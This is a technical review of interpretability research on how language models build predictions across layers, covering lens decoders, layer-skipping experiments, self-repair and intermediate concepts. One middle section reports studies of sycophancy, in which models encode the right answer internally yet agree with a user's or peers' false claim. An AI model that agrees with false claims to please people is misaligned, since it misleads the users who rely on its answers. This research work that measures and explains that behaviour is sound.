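Halawi and colleagues argue that a correct reading from the logit lens means more than a correct reading from a trained classifier, because the lens uses directions that the model itself decodes at the end. The residual sum supports this argument, since anything in GPT-J's state at layer 16 that favours the right label stays in the final sum unless a later layer cancels it. The wrong label can still overtake the right one if late heads add more to its score, and removing those heads does bring back some correct answers. Without late attention, accuracy is almost the same whether or not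 the late feed-forward layers run, so those layers do not seem to be working out the right answer afresh. "Override" is therefore a fair description of what happens to the scores in GPT-J.

It is less clear what the early preference consists of. A favourable film review contains words such as "wonderful", and a state that represents them may give "positive" a higher score than usual even if no layer has yet classified the review. Calibrated accuracy would count that as a correct answer. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the SST-2 prompts, decoding the middle layers no longer beat chance when the prompts contained wrong labels. The early success therefore depends on the ordinary meaning of the label words. This would happen if the model first judged the review and then copied a label, but also if its states merely resembled words associated with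 the text.

To test whether the model needs the middle-layer preference for the right label, researchers could erase that preference and check whether removing the copying heads still restores correct answers. If it does, the model can reach the answer without the pattern that the lens picked up.

For letter counting, the evidence favours the explanation that the model represents the correct count but does not use it. Classifiers trained to read the count do so most accurately at the position of the word itself, and no intervention has shown that the final prediction depends on the directions they use.

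### Newer models

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12 percent in six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gave the correct answer almost 100 percent of the time at layers 9 to 11 and 0 percent of the time by layer 14.

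This looks like an extreme case of a lost answer, but the measure makes it hard to interpret. Liu counts an item as correct if "dog" scores above "cat", and all the scored items describe dogs. Middle layers that favoured "dog" over "cat" on every input would also score 100 percent. Accuracy in those layers was just as high when the examples had balanced labels, and it then fell to 49 percent even though those prompts were not misleading. Decoding descriptions of cats at the middle layers would show whether those layers distinguish the two animals.

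Liu also copied attention outputs at three layers of Pythia-1B from a run with balanced labels into a run with identical labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, close to the balanced run's 0.44. This locates the effect of the labels in those attention outputs. It does not show that the original run ever had the right answer, because the copied outputs carry information from a better prompt. Zeroing the heads that most favoured the repeated label did not help.

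Copying a single wrong label cannot be the whole explanation. When Liu labelled the examples with five different nonsense words, four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog".

Other recent studies examine sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false claim. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) swaps hidden states between plain prompts and prompts that state an opinion, which has the same limitation as Liu's copying. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also includes a removal test. On prompts where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always agreed with the user, zeroing a single attention head raised accuracy by up to 44 percent and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6 percent. Removing a head adds no information from another prompt, so the rest of the network must be able to produce many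 of the right answers without that head.

However, the right answer does not seem to remain intact through the last layer. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained classifiers on ordinary four-option questions, then applied them unchanged to prompts in which a group of peers endorsed a wrong option. At the last layer, their accuracy was at most 1.5 percent under three forms of this pressure, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The state now encoded a wrong answer in the directions that normally encode the right one.

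Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a small set of attention heads that respond to false statements both in isolation and when a user asserts them. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69 to 70 percent. The model evidently uses the signal from these heads to disagree with false claims. But the additional agreement came from prompts on which the intact model disagreed, so the experiment does not show that the signal was present and overridden when the intact model agreed.

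Pandey also used the logit lens to compare prompts on which a model rejected a false claim with prompts on which it accepted one. Pandey averaged the log-odds of the model's answer against the opposite answer within each group, and took the difference between the two averages.

| Model | Largest difference | Layer | Difference at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1 | 19 of 26 | 8.9 |
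| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 30 of 32 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 | 80 of 80 | 1.9 |

Pandey interprets the earlier peaks in the two smaller models as correct answers that later layers override, and suggests that in the 70-billion-parameter model the override is spread over many layers. But a peak shows only that the two groups are furthest apart before the final layer. On the prompts where the model ended up agreeing, it could have favoured agreement at every layer. The three models also come from different developers, so something other than size may explain why the largest one lacks the earlier peak.

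## What happens when layers are removed or altered

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a layer by removing it. Causal basis extraction erases single directions from a hidden state, whereas other experiments remove or rescale everything a layer adds to it.

In 2024, Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. They found that the models tolerated these changes well except in the first and last layers. They proposed that inference has four stages: detokenization, which combines neighbouring tokens into larger units; feature engineering; prediction ensembling, which turns features into candidate next tokens; and residual sharpening, which suppresses irrelevant features. However, a model's tolerance for losing a layer does not show which other layers used its output.

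Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts of Stanford University took up that question in May 2025 in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. Most of their experiments ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found performance on it unusually sensitive to missing layers. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on three Qwen 3 models.

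### How much each layer adds

Csordás and colleagues first compared each layer's update with the hidden state it is added to. The relative contribution is the length of the update divided by the length of the state. The cosine between the update and the state is near zero if the layer writes in a new direction, positive if it strengthens what is there and negative if it erases some of it. In the toy model, the first layer adds (0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), so its relative contribution is 1 and the cosine is 0. The second adds (1, −1) to (1, 0), so its relative contribution is 1.41 and the cosine is 0.71.

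In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative contribution dropped sharply near the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. The cosine changed sign at about the same depth. The first half, apart from the earliest layers, mostly erased parts of the residual stream, and the second half strengthened what was already there.

Each layer's relative contribution should decline somewhat with depth, because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, relative contributions would fall in proportion to one over the square root of depth. Layer 80's relative contribution would then be half of layer 20's. But it would fall by only about 1 percent from layer 40 to layer 41, so this growth does not explain a sharp drop.

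### Skipping one layer at a time

To find out which later layers relied on a given layer, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt normally and then again with that layer's update left out. For every later layer l, they calculated

‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

Here u(l) is the update that layer l adds in the normal run, and ū(l) is its update when the earlier layer is missing. A value of 0 means the update did not change, and a value of 1 means the change was as large as the original update. The reported value is the highest over all positions and prompts, since an average could hide a layer that matters only rarely.

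Suppose the second layer of the toy model is the feed-forward layer with two cells. Without the first layer, the state stays at (0.5, 0.5), and the second layer adds (1, −0.75) instead of (1, −1). The relative change in the second layer's output is only 0.18, but the final probability of "dog" falls from 0.71 to 0.51. Removing a layer can therefore change the prediction substantially even when it has little effect on what the next layer adds.

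Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the updates of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. The effect on the model's output probabilities was about as large in both halves. They conclude that the late layers are important to the output but mostly do not build on one another's results.

A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a random position in the text and measured the effect only on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The architecture accounts for some of this decline, because a layer can affect later positions only through the attention of higher layers, and the last layer has none above it. But layer 41 of 80 still has 39 layers above it, so the architecture doesn't force its effect to be small.

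These results are heatmaps on a scale from 0 to 1, with no summary figure for each half, so the contrast between the halves is clearer than its exact size. The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40.

### Layers that mainly adjust the output

Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities for the current token. This is consistent with the logit lens results, in which the KL divergence from the final prediction began to fall, and the decoded top five tokens began to match the final ones, around the depth where layers stopped affecting later positions.

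If this is right, a late layer affects the prediction mostly through its direct contribution to the logits, because few later layers respond to its output. Geva and colleagues' method of reading feed-forward outputs as updates to token scores should therefore work best in the second half of the network. A layer in the first half may matter mainly because other layers use its output in their own computations, and a list of the tokens it promotes would not show that.

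The result also makes it less likely that each late layer reads the current prediction and corrects it, since a layer that did so should change its update when an earlier layer is missing. The late layers behave more as if each adds its update to a running total regardless of what the total already is. The total can approach the final prediction steadily even if no update depends on an earlier one.

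Adjusting probabilities can still change the answer. In the 24-layer GPT-2, the last layer settled a third of all predictions. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless consider it wasteful to use half the network to match a distribution when most tasks depend only on the top few tokens. But their comparison of 132 base models suggests that the extra layers do help, since deeper models scored higher on a set of benchmarks even after accounting for the width of their hidden states and feed-forward layers.

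### The same computation in smaller steps

If a deeper model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its hidden states should be hard to predict from a shallower model's. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained a linear map from each layer's state in the small model to each layer's state in the large one, and measured each map's error relative to the length of the target state vector.

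Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the large model corresponded to the middle of the small one. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the large model spreads the same computation over more layers.

That reading is plausible, but the test covers only one pair of models, and it identifies the best match without showing that it is a good one. Two models that start from the same tokens and end with similar predictions should match at both ends, whatever happens in the layers between. The error depends most on the directions in which the states vary most, so a map could have low error while missing a small component that holds a new intermediate result.

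*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) provides further support by locating the change between the two halves in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. Two of its measures are the layer where the average cosine turns from negative to positive and the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum. The table gives both as a share of total depth for the instruction-tuned models, on everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and contest mathematics (AIME24), in that order.

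| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61, 0.75, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.82, 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64, 0.75, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.93 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58, 0.69, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.92 |

The cosine turns positive between 58 and 75 percent of the way through the layers in every model, so the larger models have more layers both before and after the change. This fits the idea that larger models spread the computation over more layers.

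However, the KL divergence falls below half only at 79 to 95 percent of depth, so the states at many layers after the change in sign still decode to a distribution far from the output. Either these layers do more than make final adjustments, or the logit lens decodes their states poorly.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

A model that solves a problem in steps within one forward pass should need more layers for longer problems, because each step has to wait for the result of the one before. To test this, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score:

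d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the average effect of skipping layer l on the layers above it at later positions. The score is higher when later layers have larger effects. For four layers with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2.0, and for four equal effects it is 2.5.

They calculated the score for 20 examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE. It did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. In individual arithmetic prompts, they also replaced the hidden state of one token at a time with an average state. All the tokens, including those needed only for later steps, mattered until about the middle of the network, so the model did not seem to leave later steps to later layers.

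Hu and colleagues also found no consistent increase from easy tasks to hard ones, or in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B reasoning model, the KL measure gave layer 1 on school mathematics but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

Gupta and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in October 2025. They found that function words became readable much earlier than content words. When they decoded layer 10 with the tuned lens, the top token already matched the model's final top token almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words.

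These findings can both be true because Gupta and colleagues recorded when a token becomes readable at the position where the model predicts it, while the depth score measures which layers the computation at later positions relies on. If "the" is readable at layer 5 of 32, the other 27 layers still run, and later positions can still use their output.

The two sides also define difficulty differently. A solution to a hard problem contains many easy words. Suppose 45 of an answer's 50 tokens settle at layer 10, and the other five settle at layer 20 in an easy problem and layer 30 in a hard one. The average settling layer rises only from 11 to 12. This averaging affects Hu and colleagues' measures more than the depth score, which is based on the largest effects. But one position with a strong effect could determine that score at every level of difficulty.

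In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used questions with one-token answers to avoid averaging over tokens. Each question is based on a story that describes a chain of two to ten family relations. For example, if Michael has a son called John and John has a sister called Elizabeth, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". They used 100 stories for each chain length and decoded the last position with the logit lens.

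In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all chain lengths. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two other large models, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. These averages include stories the models got wrong, and a rise is harder to see when few answers are ever correct. Comparing only correctly answered stories would be a stronger test.

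Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, then copied the hidden state from the original story back in at one position and one layer. If this no longer restored the original answer, information about the relation had already moved to other positions. In longer stories, this information moved at earlier layers, so the models generally used more of their layers to combine information across positions.

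When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, accuracy rose at later layers for longer chains, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Models with only their attention weights fine-tuned kept their language ability and handled longer chains, but they reached their answers at similar depths regardless of chain length.

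Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic barely changed its use of depth. A transformer can evidently learn to use more layers for harder problems, although ordinary language training seems to produce little of this behavior.

*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) reports that when a method chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each input, harder tasks use the layers more evenly, especially in 8B models. This result comes from altered networks, so it is weaker evidence about how an intact model uses its layers.

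Gupta and colleagues' results therefore do not contradict the depth score. But the experiments with family stories are evidence against the stronger claim by Csordás and colleagues that models use a fixed amount of computation for every problem. At least some larger models vary their use of depth, though only modestly.

### A check on protein models

The division between early and late layers might come from text itself, since many words are easy to predict. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Mamaghan and colleagues (February 2026) repeated the skipping test on protein language models, which predict the amino acids in a protein. They studied 26 models from seven families.

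Many of these models fill in hidden tokens using both sides of the sequence, so they have no "later" positions in the usual sense. For these models, Siji and colleagues hid 15 percent of the amino acids in 40 randomly chosen proteins, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect on hidden positions outside that subset.

In most model families, skipping an early or middle layer changed later computation much more than skipping a late one, and the contrast usually grew with model size. The pattern does not depend on human language or next-token training, because it also appeared in ESM2, a family of protein models trained to predict masked amino acids. In the largest ESM2 model, with 15 billion parameters, a large share of the layers in the second half could each be skipped with little effect on the layers above.

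There were exceptions. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly in the first half. In ProGen3, which activates only part of its weights for each token, the contrast did not grow with model size. In the models that use both sides of the sequence, a second group of layers near the start also had weak effects.

Siji and colleagues conclude that late layers mainly adjust confidence without changing the predicted token. Their tuned-lens results fit this conclusion less well. In the larger ESM2 models, agreement between the decoded top token and the final one rose most in the last layers, so the lens's top token often changes near the end.

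### When later layers compensate

Removing a layer also changes the input of every layer after it, and those layers may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as a question about which sport an athlete played.

"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected because replacing a layer's output removes its direct contribution and can also disrupt later layers.

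In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the top token's logit. Late feed-forward layers normally lowered that logit, and they compensated by lowering it less when attention had raised it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If a layer directly contributes 10 to a token's logit, removing it might then lower the logit by only about 3.

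A small drop in performance after a layer is removed is therefore weak evidence that the layer was unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more robust to removal. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain self-repair in general.

The measure Csordás and colleagues used on Llama counts any change in a later layer's update, including self-repair, in which the later layer compensates for the missing output. In the first half of the model, a high value could therefore mean that a later layer used the missing output, compensated for its loss, or both. Low values in the second half suggest that later layers neither used the missing output much nor made large changes to replace it. They do not rule out self-repair entirely, because a change that restores a single token's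 logit can still be a small part of a long vector.

Interactions of this kind also occur in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The cosine between neighbouring updates averaged about −0.2, which means that the second update cancels a fifth of the first if both have the same length.

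To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, they multiplied the first layer's update by factors from 0 to 2. The larger the update, the more strongly the second layer's output opposed it. When they removed the update completely, the second layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing update, replacing some of it.

The cancellation was selective. In some of the strongest directions of the first layer's update, the next layer removed about one unit for every unit added, while in others it added about half a unit more. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For "202" at the end of "1,808,202", the candidates might include "hundred", "thousand" and "million".

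It is risky to treat a single layer's output as a lasting update to token scores, because the next layer may cancel part of it. The researchers did not find this cancellation in GPT-2, where much of the early evidence for gradual prediction comes from. Results from GPT-2 may therefore make the updates look more permanent than they are in newer models.

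## Information in the hidden state that does not appear as the next token

Layers in the first half of a network matter largely because they write information to the hidden state that later layers and later positions use. This information need not resemble the next token, so a decoder that ranks next tokens may miss it or translate it into a token that the model is not about to output.

### Latin letters on the way to another script

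Transliteration, or writing a word in a different script, gives a clear example. *The Latin Substrate* examines Llama-2-13B as it converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Under the logit lens, layers 20 to 40 gave "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the romanised form "kaduva" that do not appear in the model's output, before Devanagari characters replaced them.

The study measured this effect as the share of generation steps at which a romanised piece ranks first with a probability above 0.1. Across about 130 words and five target scripts, such pieces appeared regularly in the last ten layers of all five models. They are poor predictions, because the model almost never outputs those tokens there, and they would count as errors under KL divergence from the final prediction. But they spell the right word, so a decoded token can carry information about the answer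 even when the model is very unlikely to output it.

The readings in *The Latin Substrate* don't show whether the model needs the romanised form. The paper calls them "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence". For example, the state might represent how the word sounds, and resemble the output vectors of "ka" and "va" only because those tokens correspond to the same sounds.

The study's interventions concern the choice of script. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers ran prompts in romanised Hindi and replaced the outputs of five late attention heads with those from the same prompts in Devanagari. All 70 answers switched to Devanagari when they did this at every generated token, and 36 percent switched when they did it only at the first. The prompts were ordinary requests, not transliteration tasks, and the researchers did not intervene on any romanised intermediate step. Testing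 such a step would mean erasing "ka" from the hidden state and checking whether the model still produced the right Devanagari character.

### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic intervened on the words they decoded in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. Their decoder, the Jacobian lens, is designed to find words the model is disposed to output now or at any later point in the text.

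A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. In this case it records how much each entry of the last hidden state changes when an entry of an earlier hidden state changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed these slopes on a thousand passages of text and averaged them:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state after layer l at position t, and L is the last layer. The average runs over all passages, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Decoding a state h at layer l then takes one extra multiplication:

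JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) h))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. J(l) adds the later layers' average response to a small change in the hidden state. Because the average includes later positions, a direction can score highly for "spider" if it tends to make the model write "spider" ten tokens later.

In the toy network with the quarter turn, the tuned lens could learn both to undo the turn and to add the second layer's (1, −1). The Jacobian lens only undoes the turn, because added constants don't change a slope. It turns the state (0, 1) into (1, 0), which is what the state contained before the second layer contributed anything, and "dog" and "the" tie at 0.42.

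The separation is less clean in a real model. If later layers turn one concept into another in most contexts, their average response includes that step, so the Jacobian lens can also show the second concept somewhat before the model computes it.

Of the three lenses, the tuned lens predicted Sonnet 4.5's next token best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst through most of the model. But the Jacobian lens was better at finding intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six, followed by the logit lens. On a prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the layers onwards, with "Mars"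 at lower ranks in some of those layers.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens without its learned constant gave nearly the same distributions as the logit lens. The constant is the same for every text, so the tuned lens's advantage at these depths did not come from the hidden state. The tuned lens for Pythia may behave differently, but this is what one would expect if the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers came from the decoder.

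### Swapping one unspoken word for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether decoded words affect the model's answer by exchanging one for another. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider, and the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. This lens gives each token its own direction in the hidden state. The researchers measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts at every position, and ran the remaining layers. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

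On 50 prompts of this kind, with a replacement drawn at random from the same category, the answer changed to match the replacement 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that later layers compute the number from the animal, rather than the swap exchanging the answers directly because the "spider" direction already contains some of "8".

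The same method has been used to test whether an intermediate form affects the output, which *The Latin Substrate* does not test. This test involved translation between languages rather than scripts. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", and its middle layers decoded partly to the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long", so the English intermediate affected the output in this example.

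Other experiments show that a word can be readable in the hidden state without the model using it. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages and swapped the name of each passage's language in the hidden state. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in both tasks, but only naming an author depended on it.

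Line lengths gave the opposite result. When the model continued a text with lines of even width, it broke them at about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers and swapping numbers had no effect. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46. In this task, the lens showed numbers at 20 positions, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The model evidently tracks line length in both tasks, but the length is in a form the lens can decode only when the model is asked for it.

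The readable part of the hidden state is small but has a large effect for its size. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each hidden state by adding together a few of the lens's token directions, usually no more than 25. This part, which they call the J-space, accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states. To test its effect, they built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, and swapping the remainder changed it on 28 percent. When they swapped the remainder but held the part inside the J-space at its original value, the answer changed on 6 percent.

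Removing the ten strongest of these directions at each position, across enough layers, brought accuracy on the two-step questions close to zero. The removal left out directions for tokens the model was about to output. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly fell. On school mathematics, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced steps it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

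These results are good evidence that the model uses some of the decoded words in its computation. They are weaker evidence that the J-space is special in general, because its directions are by definition the ones that tend to change what the model says. In a test that applied one swap to several questions about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France, only 76 of 192 attempts succeeded, and number words were among the worst. The model may represent small numbers in a way that no single token direction matches. Some readings make no sense to a human reader, and nearly all readings in the first third of the layers are noise, which could reflect the model itself or a failure of the lens.

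Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, according to which a mental state becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses the company invited, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory's neuronal version. They say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project, while the work was still changing, partly in response to those questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to peer review than to an independent test. Anthropic has released code and a demonstration on open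 models, so others can check the method there, but repeating the Claude experiments requires access to Claude's weights.

### Writing at right angles to the answer

If much of the state serves other purposes, most of what the layers write should point away from the final prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured this in small models with the dimensions of the 12-layer GPT-2. Nine training runs differed only in their random seed, and the figures are averages over the five that produced a usable model. Oskin decoded the output of each attention and feed-forward layer with the logit lens, then measured the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means the layer's output points exactly towards the final prediction, and 90° means the two are unrelated.

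Attention outputs lay at angles between 75° and 96° to the final prediction at every depth. Feed-forward outputs averaged 84.5° over layers 1 to 7 and turned towards the prediction in the last four layers, reaching about 55° at the end. The share of the squared length of a layer's logits that lies along the final prediction is less than 1 percent at 84.5° and about a third at 55°.

The unembedding matrix has 50,257 output vectors in a space of 768 dimensions. These almost certainly span the space, and if they do, every direction changes the score of some token. Oskin therefore overstates the case in describing the off-axis directions as ones the matrix throws away. In the toy model, the final logits are 2 for "dog", −1 for "cat" and 1 for "the". A layer that adds (0, 1) contributes 0, 1 and 1 to these logits. That contribution is at exactly 90° to the final logits, but adding it to the final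 state would still lower the probability of "dog" from 0.71 to 0.47, because it raises the scores of the other two tokens. Oskin's own breakdown of the logits shows the same thing on a larger scale, with layers promoting many tokens other than the final one and these contributions mostly cancelling by the end.

Oskin's main question is why the content stays off-axis. Attention averages vectors from different positions. If these vectors carried next-token predictions, averaging would mix the predictions for different positions. To test this, Oskin took the vectors that attention averages and rotated them slightly towards the output. A 10° rotation increased the model's loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and a 20° rotation increased it 84 times as much. When each position kept its own rotated vector and attention did no averaging, the ratios dropped to 1.05 and 1.14.

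These ratios are large partly because a small random rotation does little harm. At 40°, where random rotations also do damage, the ratio was only 16. The control without averaging would also reveal little if removing the averaging had already ruined the predictions, since no rotation could then make much difference. Even so, the result gives a plausible reason for keeping some content away from the output directions, at least for attention. Feed-forward layers do not average across positions, and Oskin suggests that they write away from the output directions because the content they work with already lies away from them.

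The last layers form the prediction mostly by adding new content to the hidden state, as the residual sum suggests, rather than by rotating the accumulated content towards the output directions. Oskin fitted the best single rotation from the state at layer 8 to the state at layer 11 and found that it explained only 38 percent of the change. About 64 percent of the later state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. The state also became 1.74 times as long, whereas a rotation preserves length. The last feed-forward layer supplied about a third of the final token's logit, and attention directly supplied almost none. Under the logit lens, the final token ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, and only from the last layer in 39 percent of cases.

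The directions that represent concepts within the off-axis content rotated together by about 29° from one layer to the next. This is a more specific form of the representational drift that Belrose and colleagues inferred from covariance.

Oskin also trained models to be readable at every depth. One method penalised the KL divergence between each layer's decoded prediction and the final one. As the penalty grew, the angle of the middle layers fell from 75° to 15°, but perplexity rose from 19 to 28. Penalising the angle alone seemed to work better, with six usable models averaging a perplexity of 19.5, against 19.2 for ordinary training.

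In these six models, however, the feed-forward layers added 9,103 to the final token's logit, compared with 255 in the ordinary models, and attention subtracted 8,113. A network can thus show its answer from the first layers and predict text normally even when that answer is the small difference between two large opposing terms. These results come from one researcher's models of about 125 million parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

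### What survives in the final scores

The scores of the other tokens can contain information that the next token does not reveal. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models pictures of simple coloured objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" They trained classifiers to recover details of the picture from the hidden states, from tuned-lens scores at every layer, and from the final logits. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns show accuracy for the object in the question, and the last shows the average error in counting the other objects.

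| Source of information | Colour | Shape | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores of "yes" and "no", all layers | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Final logits, two tokens per layer of the model | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
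| The same, with only the top 20 visible | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

The final scores of "yes" and "no" contain almost no information about the object's colour, because the colour doesn't affect the answer once the model has found the object. The scores decoded for the same two tokens at earlier layers contain a good deal, so they vary partly with details that are irrelevant to the answer. A change in an intermediate prediction is therefore not always a step towards the final one.

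A classifier could get some of this accuracy from the wording of the question, which always names the object's shape and sometimes its colour. But Fedzechkina and colleagues also recovered attributes that the question did not mention, though less accurately. They say image noise can be predicted with high accuracy from the top two logits, but across the three models, a classifier using those logits identified the type of noise only 37 to 51 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance.

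With more tokens, the final logits did about as well as the same number of tuned-lens scores, because each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the entries of the normalised last state. With enough logits, one can solve for the state. In the toy model, the logits of "dog" and "cat" are the state's two entries. The unembedding step preserves this information, and choosing one token then discards nearly all of it.

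The classifiers show what someone could extract from these numbers, but not whether the model uses that information. The practical concern is privacy, because some companies let customers see the 20 highest scores, and even those scores revealed more than the answer did.

### What accumulates, and for which position

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, so it cannot add information about the text that the hidden state lacked. In that sense, output information does not literally build up through these layers. A feed-forward layer can, however, convert information, so that something the state only implied now raises the score of a particular token. In Oskin's models, the last few feed-forward layers did most of this conversion.

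The final token's score accumulates across layers because the logits are a sum, but that sum does not measure how much of the hidden state is devoted to the token. Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the state decoded to "orange" under the Jacobian lens over a range of layers, and the rest of "crookedly" replaced it in the final few. The state held information about oranges, which copying the word did not require, as well as the next token. A measure that tracks only the next token would have shown only a late prediction.

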